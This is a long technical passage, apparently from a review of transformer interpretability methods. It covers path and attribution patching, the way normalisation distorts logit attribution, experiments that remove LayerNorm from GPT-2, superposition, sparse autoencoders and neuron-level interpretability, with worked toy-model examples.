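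Later layers can also respond to a patch without any backup. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent blocks partly reverse each other's writes during normal runs in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2 but not GPT-2. The next block adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous block's write, so patching a block in one of these models changes how much the next block removes.

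Rushing and Nanda think circuit searches can work despite partial repair, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out. Complete repair is more serious because it can hide an important component altogether. They suggest path patching as one way to limit the problem.

### The cost of testing every edge

If each head counts as one receiver, GPT-2 Small has 11,611 edges. Separating each head's query, key and value inputs raises the count to 32,491. The much larger gpt-oss-120b has about 2.7 million edges even without that separation. Path patching must test each edge separately, on many pairs of prompts. Testing finer units this way is infeasible. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla.

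Barez and colleagues describe an algorithm called ACDC that saves work by searching backwards from the output. It patches each edge that leads into the output and removes those whose effect is below a chosen threshold. It then repeats the test on the edges leading into the remaining components. The result depends on the threshold and on any self-repair that earlier removals trigger.

Attribution patching replaces the separate tests with an estimate from derivatives. For an edge from a sender to a receiver,

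estimated effect = (w' − w) · g

where g is the derivative of the output with respect to the receiver's input. The additive stream helps here too. Because the input is a sum, the same g applies to every sender, and one backward pass through the model gives g for every receiver. With the runs on the two prompts, that makes three passes in total, however many edges there are. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, credits the edge version to Syed and colleagues.

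The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly between the two values. In the toy model, the neuron is on, so A's logit changes one for one with either coordinate of the MLP's input. The estimate is therefore that removing the head's (0, 4) lowers A's logit by 4, but the true effect is 2, because the neuron switches off halfway. Averaging the derivative over all values of the head's write between 4 and 0 gives 0.5, and multiplying by 4 gives the correct effect of 2. A common variant averages the derivative similarly, at a few points between the two prompts' embeddings.

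Kramár and colleagues were more concerned with components that the estimate misses. If a head gives almost all its attention to one token, a slight change in its query has almost no effect, so the derivative is near zero. Substituting the query from another prompt might still redirect its attention completely. They correct this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using derivatives only for what follows. The estimate can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, because a small error in either can make the estimated total far too small.

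The large errors may be few enough to fix individually. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a test on GPT-2. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) flags heads with suspect estimates and applies a second-order correction only to those. Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking components by their estimates and then patching the top ones exactly. This removes false positives but misses components that were ranked too low.

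### Reading edges from a single run

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) proposes UNPACK, a method that needs no second prompt, derivatives or training. It treats heads and MLPs alike, as components that compute scores, turn them into weights, and write a weighted sum of values. The weights are a head's attention to earlier positions or an MLP's neuron activations. UNPACK freezes these weights at their measured values. Each score depends on the stream through a sum, so the method can divide the score among the earlier components whose writes produced it.

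The procedure starts with each component's attribution to the logit and works backwards. It divides a component's credit among the positions or neurons that produced its output, then passes each share to earlier components in proportion to what they contributed to the relevant scores or values. A head's credit is split equally among its query, key and value inputs. The model's equations don't determine this equal split, but the results changed little under the alternatives that Chen, Plaat and van Stein tried.

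In the toy model, the MLP has 2 points of credit for A. The embedding contributes 1 to its neuron's score and the head contributes 4, so UNPACK passes 0.4 points to the embedding and 1.6 to the head.

| Edge into the MLP | Fall in A when the edge is cut | Attribution patching | UNPACK credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the embedding | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| From the head | 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Sum of the two rows | 3 | 5 | 2 |

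UNPACK's credits add up to the MLP's actual contribution, but neither credit matches the effect of cutting the corresponding edge. Cutting both edges at once lowers A by 2, not 3, because the MLP contributes only 2 points.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein compared UNPACK with the indirect-object circuit on 100 prompts. For the name movers' queries, the S-inhibition heads had a median rank of 1 among earlier heads and appeared every time. For the name movers' keys, the S-inhibition heads had a median rank of 10 and appeared 48% of the time. The method therefore recovered both the connection and the input it uses. It also ranked the duplicate-token and induction heads first and second for the S-inhibition heads' values, and the previous-token heads third for the induction heads' keys.

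These rankings leave out the first layer, which contains two of the three duplicate-token heads. Including it made some ranks worse, because its components received high credit on every prompt. To separate these components from the heads that matter for the task, the researchers ran UNPACK on matched prompts without a repeated name. On these prompts, heads from the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the first-layer components appeared about as often as before. So UNPACK can trace a route from one prompt, but this check of whether the route belongs to the task requires a second prompt. The researchers could not make the distinction for another known circuit, which completes a range of years with a later year, because they had no suitable second prompt.

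## How normalisation disturbs the sum

Path patching to the final state and direct logit attribution both measure a component's direct effect on the logits, but they can give different results. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by its size, so removing one component's write changes the scale of all the others. Path patching recomputes this divisor after the change, while direct logit attribution keeps it at its original value.

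### What folds into the weights

Written as formulas, LayerNorm and RMSNorm are:

LayerNorm(x) = G (x − μ) / σ + β, where σ = √(mean of (x_i − μ)² + ε)

RMSNorm(x) = G x / σ, where σ = √(mean of x_i² + ε)

Here μ is the mean of the vector's coordinates. G is a diagonal matrix of learned weights called the gain, β is a learned vector called the bias, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The model recomputes μ and σ at every position. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), most open-weight language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm.

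Much of this is linear. If z is the vector after centring and division, and the next layer multiplies its input by W and adds b, then

W (G z + β) + b = (W G) z + (W β + b)

An analyst can fold the gain and bias into the next layer's weights without changing what the model computes. Subtracting the mean is a linear step that removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1), leaving 767 of GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions. Centring each write separately gives the same total as centring the sum, so the analyst can also fold this step into the matrices that write to the stream.

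The division by σ can't be folded into the neighbouring weights, because σ depends on the vector being divided. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, identify it as the only step of normalisation that a model still has to compute for every input. The division changes a vector's length but not its direction. Doubling every write to the residual stream also doubles σ, so the output stays the same, whereas the output of a linear map would double.

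### The toy model with a final normalisation

Suppose the toy model divides its final state by its length before the unembedding. In two dimensions, this is RMSNorm with a gain of 1/√2. (LayerNorm would leave nothing to study, because centring and dividing two unequal coordinates always gives 1 and −1 in some order.)

The final state (3, 4) has length 5, so the normalised logits are 0.6 and 0.8. If we hold the length fixed at 5, each attribution is divided by 5, and the head's attribution for A is still 0. If we instead remove the head's write from the final sum while the MLP keeps writing (2, 0), the state becomes (3, 0) and its length falls to 3. A's logit rises from 0.6 to 1.0, so the head's write had lowered it by 0.4.

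| Component | Attribution to A | Actual direct effect on A | Attribution to B | Actual direct effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Attention head | 0 | −0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| MLP | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Sum | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

The attributions add up to the logits, but the actual effects don't. Let σ' be the divisor after the removal of a write w from the final state x. Then

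actual direct effect = attribution + (1/σ − 1/σ') × (the logit of x − w before division)

For the head and A, this is 0 + (1/5 − 1/3) × 3 = −0.4. The correction depends on the logit of everything that remains, so it can matter even when the write is small. Suppose a component adds 0.2 to a logit of 20, and removing it shrinks the divisor by 0.5%. The rest of the logit then grows by about 0.1, which offsets half the loss. Comparing two logits doesn't remove the error either. The head's attribution to B minus A is 0.8, but its actual effect on that difference is 1.2.

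### Confidence neurons

Some neurons affect the output almost entirely through the divisor. Suppose the toy model's stream has a third coordinate that neither token's logit depends on, and a neuron writes (0, 0, 12). The final state becomes (3, 4, 12), which has length 13, so the logits fall to 0.23 and 0.31. B still leads, but its probability drops from 55% to 52%, even though the neuron's attribution is zero for both tokens.

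In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons like this in the last MLP layer of GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. These neurons have unusually long output vectors but barely change the relative sizes of the logits. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the stream's 768 directions have almost no effect on the logits, and these neurons write almost exclusively along them.

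To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activation at its average and measured how much the model's loss changed, once with the divisor free to change and once with it frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six confidence neurons they differed a lot, and in some cases the effect with a frozen divisor was a small fraction of the total effect. The researchers point out that direct logit attribution would have missed these neurons.

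When a text repeats itself, induction heads predict that the repetition will continue, and confidence neurons make that prediction less certain. This slightly raises the model's loss when the repetition does continue, but limits the loss when it doesn't.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

If the division causes errors, one remedy is to build a model without it. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, did this with GPT-2 Small, and Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four GPT-2 sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced σ with a constant, its average over many tokens, so that only linear steps remained. Replacing every σ at once ruined the model beyond repair, so they worked through it in stages:

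1. Fine-tune the model normally for 20 to 50 steps.
2. Replace σ before the first block's MLP, train for a few steps while the loss recovers, and continue block by block.
3. Do the same for the inputs to the queries and keys, and then for the inputs to the values.
4. Replace σ in the final normalisation and train a little longer.

An extra penalty during training pushed the stream toward a similar size at every position. An earlier version without the penalty worked for GPT-2 Small but failed on the larger models. The control for each model was a copy fine-tuned for the same number of steps with LayerNorm in place.

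| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Loss with LayerNorm | Loss without LayerNorm | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

These are cross-entropy losses on OpenWebText, the fine-tuning dataset. An increase of 0.025 means the model gives the correct token about 2.5% less probability on geometric average. On a filtered version of The Pile, a broader dataset, the models without LayerNorm had losses 0.025 to 0.096 higher than the best version with it. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap.

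The filtering hides a serious failure: on the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with about 2.5 for the versions with it. Nearly all of this came from three samples containing characters such as tabs and form feeds in combinations that were missing from the fine-tuning data. The loss on single tokens in these samples reached the millions. The median loss was 1.09, only slightly higher than the original model's 1.01. Division by σ limits how large the logits can get, because the vector that reaches the unembedding always has about the same length before the gain is applied. With a constant divisor, an unusual input can produce a very large residual stream and therefore very large logits, which cause an enormous loss when the model is confidently wrong.

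### Interpretability methods without LayerNorm

Baroni and colleagues then compared direct logit attribution with the actual direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 text sequences. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. It was 58% in the fine-tuned control and zero in the model without LayerNorm. The zero follows from the algebra, since the correction term vanishes when σ' equals σ. The 49% figure is empirical, and it is large for an approximation that analysts use routinely. However, the comparison covers only attention heads in one small model and only the logit of the correct token. A change of scale that moves all logits by the same amount counts towards the discrepancy without affecting any probability.

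Removing LayerNorm did not improve attribution patching. There was good reason to expect an improvement, because a normalised output doesn't respond to changes along the stream's own direction. The derivative in that direction is zero, so an estimate based on derivatives can miss a large change that starts out that way. On 480 prompts from the indirect-object task, the researchers patched the whole stream before each block and compared the estimates with the real effects. The average improvement from removing LayerNorm was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers.

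The main errors must therefore come from the other nonlinear parts, the attention softmax and the MLPs. The toy model's ReLU caused the same kind of error earlier, even though that model had no normalisation. This result comes from one task in one small model and may not hold for every use of attribution patching, but it suggests that removing LayerNorm fixes the last step without fixing the errors from the layers before it.

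The confidence neurons were still present in the altered models, with the same long output vectors, but they no longer worked. In the original GPT-2 Medium, fixing the top three at their averages lowered the entropy of the predictions (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) by over 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, doing so changed neither. That version was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 in the original.

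Losing these neurons explains only part of the damage. Disabling the top three in the fine-tuned control for GPT-2 Small made its entropy match that of the model without LayerNorm, but a gap of about 0.06 in the loss remained. In GPT-2 XL, disabling the top three neurons moved the model's confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models.

Removing LayerNorm also changed other internals. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the stream at the first position grows from a length of about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer, far longer than at other positions. Without LayerNorm, its length stays between about 300 and 500. The share of heads that give at least 30% of their attention to the first token fell from 55% to 45%. A circuit found in the altered model may therefore not exist in the same form in the original, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution about substituting one model for the other.

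### Later removal experiments

Later work has simplified the procedure but has not applied it to larger models. In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) replaced the long schedule with a single gate that fades out all the chosen divisions together. On the four GPT-2 models, they got losses close to those of Baroni and colleagues. They also trained new models with 1 to 30 million parameters on simple stories, fading out the division during training. Removing it inside the blocks raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%.

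Kanavalau and colleagues found that the final normalisation has a separate role in training. Without it, a model that already gives the right token the highest probability can lower its loss just by making its stream longer. If the toy model had no normalisation, doubling its final state from (3, 4) to (6, 8) would raise B's probability from 73% to 88%. With normalisation, the doubling would not change the probability, so it could not lower the loss. When they removed the final normalisation without replacing it, the logits grew rapidly. A penalty that held the stream near a fixed size prevented most of this growth.

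It also seems to have prevented the failure on unusual text. Their GPT-2 XL with no normalisation anywhere had a loss of 2.65 on the unfiltered Pile, compared with 130 for the earlier version. The failure therefore came from how the earlier team removed LayerNorm, not from the lack of LayerNorm itself.

Only the final normalisation matters for direct logit attribution, because no other comes between the finished sum and the logits. Kanavalau and colleagues found it the hardest normalisation to remove. Their most stable models keep it, so attribution in those models is still approximate.

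Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removed all 25 LayerNorms from a model of GPT-2 Small's size, which raised the loss by only 0.0087. The model used simpler functions than GPT-2 for its attention weights and neurons, because Somani wanted to prove facts about circuits with an automated solver. In a smaller test model, a circuit without normalisation needed about 66,000 logical assertions per edge, compared with 113,000 for one with a normalisation designed for the solver.

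GPT-2 XL is still the largest model in any of these experiments. Baroni and colleagues left newer models for future work, and neither follow-up removed normalisation from a pretrained model of the Llama or Qwen generation.

### Normalising a layer's output

Some newer models make matters harder by normalising in a different place. With F for an attention or MLP layer, four arrangements are in use:

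| What the model normalises | Update | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The stream after each addition | norm(x + F(x)) | The original transformer |
| Each layer's input | x + F(norm(x)) | GPT-2, gpt-oss, Llama 3, Gemma 1 |
| Each layer's input and output | x + norm(F(norm(x))) | Gemma 2, 3 and 4, GLM-4 9B |
| Each layer's output | x + norm(F(x)) | OLMo 2 and 3 |

The names for these arrangements vary. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, group OLMo 2 with Gemma 2, while *LayerRoPE* (2026) calls OLMo 2 "Post-Norm", a label that usually refers to the original transformer. OLMo 2's report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), gives the update as x + RMSNorm(Attention(x)), which leaves the input to attention unnormalised. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) confirms that OLMo 3 kept this form, and *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026)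 traces the change in the Gemma family to Gemma 2.

Developers adopted output normalisation to make training more stable. Kim and colleagues found that when a model normalises only its layers' inputs, training can make the variance of the stream grow exponentially with depth. Normalising the outputs as well limits the size of every write, which keeps the growth roughly linear. In their 1.5-billion-parameter models, this lowered the loss from 3.29 to 3.18.

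The stream is still an exact sum of what the layers write, but a layer's write is no longer a sum of independent pieces from its heads or neurons. Suppose two neurons in one MLP produce (3, 0) and (0, 4), and the layer divides their sum by its length before adding it to the stream. The write is (0.6, 0.8). Without the second neuron it would be (1, 0), so the first neuron's contribution depends on what the second one does. The final normalisation caused the same error, which now happens inside every layer. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) gives the algebra for Gemma 2's attention, where the size of the combined output divides every head's term.

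Ignoring output normalisation gives badly wrong numbers. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested whether the heads' separate writes in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct add up to the layer's true write, on a scale where 1 is correct. The sum gave 3.05 when it ignored the normalisation. Multiplying each head's write by the measured gain and dividing by the measured σ gave 0.9999. Freezing σ at its measured value therefore restores an exact split for a given prompt. In Llama 3.1, which normalises only inputs, the unadjusted sum gave 1.0008.

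An analyst also cannot fold the output gain into the next layer's weights, because the next operation is an addition, as the model card *gemma 4 E2B FlashNorm* explains for Gemma 4. The card also reports that the division before attention is redundant, because Gemma 4 normalises each head's queries, keys and values again, which cancels any earlier change of scale. Skipping the division altered the logits by less than 0.001.

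OLMo 2's arrangement helps interpretability because its MLPs read the stream itself, not a rescaled copy. The input to each neuron's nonlinear function therefore splits exactly into one term per earlier write. Attention benefits less, because OLMo 2 also normalises its queries and keys, so the attention scores are still divided by the sizes of those vectors.

### Dynamic Tanh

Another approach is to train models without any division from the start. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced each normalisation with a function they call Dynamic Tanh:

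DyT(x) = G tanh(αx) + β

Here α is a single learned number, and tanh is an S-shaped function that is nearly straight around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. It is applied to each coordinate separately, without computing the size of the vector. Zhu and colleagues used this function in Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens. The loss was the same as with RMSNorm at 34 and 70 billion parameters and 0.01 higher at 7 and 13 billion. These models are much larger than those in the removal experiments, so this result is the best evidence that large language models don't need to divide by the size of the stream.

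Replacing normalisation with an elementwise tanh doesn't make the models linear, because tanh(a + b) is not tanh(a) + tanh(b). With α = 0.5 and no gain or bias, A's logit in the toy model is tanh(0.5 × 3) = 0.91. The embedding's 1 and the MLP's 2 would give 0.46 and 0.76 on their own, which add up to 1.22. Removing the head no longer changes A's logit, since the head writes only to the other coordinate, but components that write to the same coordinate interfere with each other.

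In one respect, Dynamic Tanh is further from linear than the function it replaces. Division by σ scales every coordinate of a vector equally, so an analyst can freeze it with one number per position. Freezing Dynamic Tanh takes a separate multiplier for each coordinate, here 0.30 for the first and 0.24 for the second, and the vector's direction changes. The function's effect also depends on the choice of coordinates, so rotating the stream and the weight matrices together would now change the model's behaviour.

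Most values are small enough for this to make little difference. Zhu and colleagues plotted the inputs and outputs of LayerNorm in trained image and speech models and found that about 99% of the points lay in a nearly straight range. The rest were extreme values in a few coordinates, which LayerNorm squashed. They suggest that normalisation is useful because of this squashing, which Dynamic Tanh reproduces. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) introduces a successor that is also nonlinear in each coordinate. It uses erf, a function similar to tanh, and did better than both Dynamic Tanh and ordinary normalisation on image, speech and DNA tasks.

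Some calculations take less computation with Dynamic Tanh because it acts on each coordinate separately. *SCALAR* (2025), a study of how features in successive layers interact, used it in its test models because computing the derivatives of an MLP block with LayerNorm would have taken too much computation.

### Nuisance or computation

Interpretability researchers usually treat normalisation as a nuisance they can freeze and ignore. Removal experiments seem to support this approach, since GPT-2 models lose little performance when a constant replaces σ. Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm can't play a substantial role in language modelling.

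The opposing view is that the division is a nonlinear function like any other, and that networks can compute with it. Winsor (2022), in *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, trained a network three units wide with LayerNorm as its only nonlinear part. It learned to separate two interlocking spirals, which no linear function can do. But that network had to use the division, whereas a language model also has MLPs and attention. The confidence neurons are better evidence, because they occur in ordinary language models and can act only through the division.

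The original model relied on the division, but the removal experiments show that a model can learn to manage without it. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, the online account of the first removal, Heimersheim reports that each replacement raised GPT-2 Small's loss from 3.0 to about 3.5, and sometimes to around 5, before fine-tuning brought it back down. In GPT-2, the division seems mostly to keep the scale steady and adjust confidence, which other parts of the model can largely take over.

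Freezing σ is therefore enough for comparing the writes on one prompt, because it never changes their relative sizes, but it is unreliable for predicting the effect of removing a write, for single logits and for anything to do with confidence. At the final normalisation, an analyst can avoid the problem without rerunning the model, by subtracting the write from the final state, computing the new σ and reapplying the unembedding. This does not work for the normalisations inside the blocks, because a new divisor there changes what the next layer computes, and every later layer has to run again.

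## Superposition, or more features than dimensions

Direct logit attribution and path patching trace a prediction to components, but people rarely explain a prediction in those terms. They would rather know that the model has represented the text as French, or its subject as a city. Researchers call a property of the input a feature if the model represents it, and usually suppose that each feature has its own direction in the stream. With f_i for the strength of feature i and d_i for its direction, they hope to write

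x = Σ_i f_i d_i

The architecture guarantees only that the residual stream is a sum of component outputs. One head may write several features together, and several components may write the same one, as the three name movers in GPT-2 Small all wrote "Mary". An analyst therefore has to find the feature directions separately. This would be fairly easy if the directions were all perpendicular, because the dot product with each direction would then measure only that feature. But a stream with 768 dimensions can have at most 768 perpendicular directions.

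In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions. They called this superposition. Similar ideas appeared earlier in neuroscience and in compressed sensing, a mathematical method for recovering long, mostly zero vectors from a few measurements.

### Three features in two dimensions

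Take a stream with two dimensions and three features, whose directions have length 1 and lie at 120 degrees to each other:

d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (−1/2, √3/2), d_3 = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two feature directions is −1/2. Suppose later components measure each feature by taking the dot product of the stream with that feature's direction and then applying a ReLU.

| Features active at strength 1 | Stream | Readings for 1, 2 and 3 | After the ReLU |
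|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When feature 1 is active alone, the readings for the other two are wrong by −1/2, and the ReLU removes both errors. When two features are active, each of their readings is half what it should be. When all three are active, they cancel out, and no later component could distinguish the result from an empty stream.

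Overlap therefore pays only if features are seldom active together. Suppose each feature is either on at strength 1 or off, independently of the others. The alternative to overlap is to give two features perpendicular directions and always guess the average for the third. The expected squared error, added over the three features, is:

| Chance that each feature is on | Three overlapping directions, with ReLU | Two perpendicular directions |
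|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.017 | 0.090 |
| 1% | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |

When each feature is on for 1% of inputs, two or more are on together in only about one input in 3,400, and overlap is about 65 times better than leaving a feature out. Without the ReLU, the readings of −1/2 would count as errors even when only one feature is on, and overlap would never be better than leaving a feature out.

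Elhage, Hume and colleagues observed the same trade-off in training. Their networks had to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. With 20 features and five dimensions, a linear network always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network with a ReLU at the output did the same when features were often active. As features became rarer, it began to store extra ones, starting with the less important. At first it stored them in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

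The researchers also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

A feature's dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension it gets, is D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)², where W_i is the feature's learned direction and Ŵ_i is that direction scaled to length 1. For each feature in a triangle, this is 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, so the three features together use two dimensions. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, feature dimensionalities clustered at 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. "Toy Models of Superposition" suggests that this geometry is probably partly a peculiarity of its toy model.

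A real stream has many more dimensions. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.04 in size, so one active feature barely changes the reading of another. But these errors accumulate, and with 100 random features active at strength 1, the typical error in a reading is about 0.36.

### Why the stream has no natural axes

Feature directions could in principle coincide with the stream's coordinates, which would make them easy to find. But rotating the stream together with its matrices leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so the architecture gives them no reason to. For any rotation matrix R, RMSNorm without its gain satisfies

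RMSNorm(Rx) = R RMSNorm(x)

because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length. With the gain folded into the neighbouring weights, the rest is bookkeeping, which *ARO* (2026) sets out for current transformers. Every matrix W that writes to the stream becomes RW, and every matrix that reads from it becomes WR^T. The rotations then cancel, since (WR^T)(Rx) = Wx. Researchers say that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that the architecture doesn't single out any set of axes.

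Neurons have a privileged basis because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. If two neurons have inputs of (1, −1), a ReLU gives (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). No adjustment of the later weights can undo the effect of the rotation for every input. *Toy Models of Superposition* treats a privileged basis as a minimum condition for asking what a single neuron means. Having a privileged basis doesn't guarantee that features line up with neurons.

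Trained models nevertheless have a few coordinates in their residual streams with very large values, which Ferrando and colleagues describe as "outlier dimensions". They cite work in which removing these coordinates badly damaged performance. They also cite the suggestion that the coordinates result from the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training.

Most language models train with Adam or a close variant, which divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's gradient. On the first step, Adam turns a gradient of (3, 4) into a move along (1, 1). If you rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the old axes. Plain gradient descent moves along (3, 4) in the old axes in both cases. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) measures the difference on a small matrix-fitting task.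 Rotating the starting point changed the matrix that Adam found by about a third of its size, but changed gradient descent's result only by rounding error.

*From Attention to Activation* (2024) supports this explanation with an experiment on transformers. It introduces OrthoAdam, a version of Adam that computes its averages along rotated axes, and reports that OrthoAdam practically eliminated the outlier activations. The special coordinates therefore seem to be a by-product of training, and their existence is no reason to expect a particular coordinate to represent a concept.

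### Sparse autoencoders

If the axes are no guide, an analyst can try to learn the directions from data. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a large collection of activation vectors, here from the stream at one layer. It computes

f = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + b'

where each column of D is a candidate feature direction d_i of length 1, and f holds the strengths. Training minimises

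|x − x̂|² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, which pushes most of the f_i to zero. D typically has many more columns than the stream has dimensions, and the set of columns is called a dictionary.

The penalty shrinks feature strengths below the values that reconstruct x best. If x is one unit of d_1, the strength that minimizes the total loss is 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the autoencoder returns only 90% of the vector. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest features instead. An analyst can also skip training an autoencoder and use ready-made directions, such as a sparse set from the Jacobian lens of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

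A dictionary adds a second division of the stream to the one that the architecture provides. Writing e_i for row i of E, the input to feature i's ReLU is

e_i · x + b_i = b_i + Σ_c e_i · w_c

so it splits exactly among the components that wrote x. If the dictionary describes the final state and r = x − x̂ is what it failed to reconstruct, then with σ frozen

logit of t = Σ_i f_i (u_t · G d_i / σ) + u_t · G r / σ + a constant

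An analyst can then say that a head helped activate a feature for cities, and that this feature raised the logit of "Paris". Direct logit attribution alone could only connect the head to "Paris". But unlike the architecture's sum, the sum of features leaves a remainder, r, which affects the prediction without being attributed to any feature.

The objective also doesn't settle how many features there are. Suppose "red" and "car" have perpendicular directions and are both on at strength 1. Two separate entries incur a penalty of 2λ. A single entry for "red car", pointing halfway between them, reproduces the same vector at strength 1.41 and incurs a penalty of only 1.41λ. If the combination is common and the dictionary has a spare entry, training therefore favours using it for "red car", even if the model represents colour and object separately. A smaller dictionary has to merge features that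 a larger one would separate. Both dictionaries may reconstruct the stream well, so the reconstruction score can't establish which list of features the model uses.

### How well dictionaries describe the stream

To test what a dictionary misses, researchers replace x with its reconstruction x̂ and let the model continue. They often report the share of "loss recovered", where 0% is the loss with the vector set to zero and 100% is the original loss. This scale makes reconstructions look better than they are, because setting the vector to zero raises the loss so much. If the original loss is 3, the loss with zeros is 10 and the loss with the autoencoder is 3.5, the score is 93%, even though an increase of 0.5 is severe for a language model.

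Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, expressed this damage as lost training compute. He estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into the stream at a single layer usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. Replacing several layers at once, as circuit tracing may require, could do more harm. The estimate depends on extrapolated scaling curves, and Neel Nanda replied that the right curve is hard to find. He guessed that the autoencoders could still be useful. The figures are two years old, but the reason for distrusting the usual score still applies.

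A good reconstruction may also reveal little about what the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent social emotions in a dead fish because the analysis had not corrected for the number of comparisons. Random networks may yield plausible explanations because text itself has many properties that each occur rarely, and a random network may preserve much of this structure. A dictionary can then contain a sensible "French" feature that comes from the input rather than from training. The paper recommends that researchers test their findings against explicit alternatives. For a dictionary, the obvious alternative is another dictionary fitted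 to the same architecture before training.

Hewitt, who objected to calling the stream linear, has since questioned the assumption that features are directions. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly one adds it to the activations. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered towards one task, and their sum steered towards an unrelated third. Neither result should be possible if a feature's strength is the length of its vector and features combine by addition.

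The toy model's MLP suggests how the first result can arise. Its neuron stays off until its input passes 3, so a small push and a large push in the same direction have different effects, and a real model has many such thresholds. One objection is that the model might never produce these vectors on its own, since Hewitt optimised them for the purpose. Hewitt replies that vectors from autoencoders are no more natural, and grants that some directions may behave linearly. The experiments show that we can't trust every direction at every strength, but they don't show how often the problem arises at the strengths that occur in ordinary text.

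### The return to neurons

Researchers turned to dictionaries largely because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In the image network InceptionV1, for example, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition.

Several groups challenged this view in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and built a method for tracing circuits directly on neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, made the broadest case in October. In many current models a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as a "pole". Cammarata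 estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. For comparison, a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

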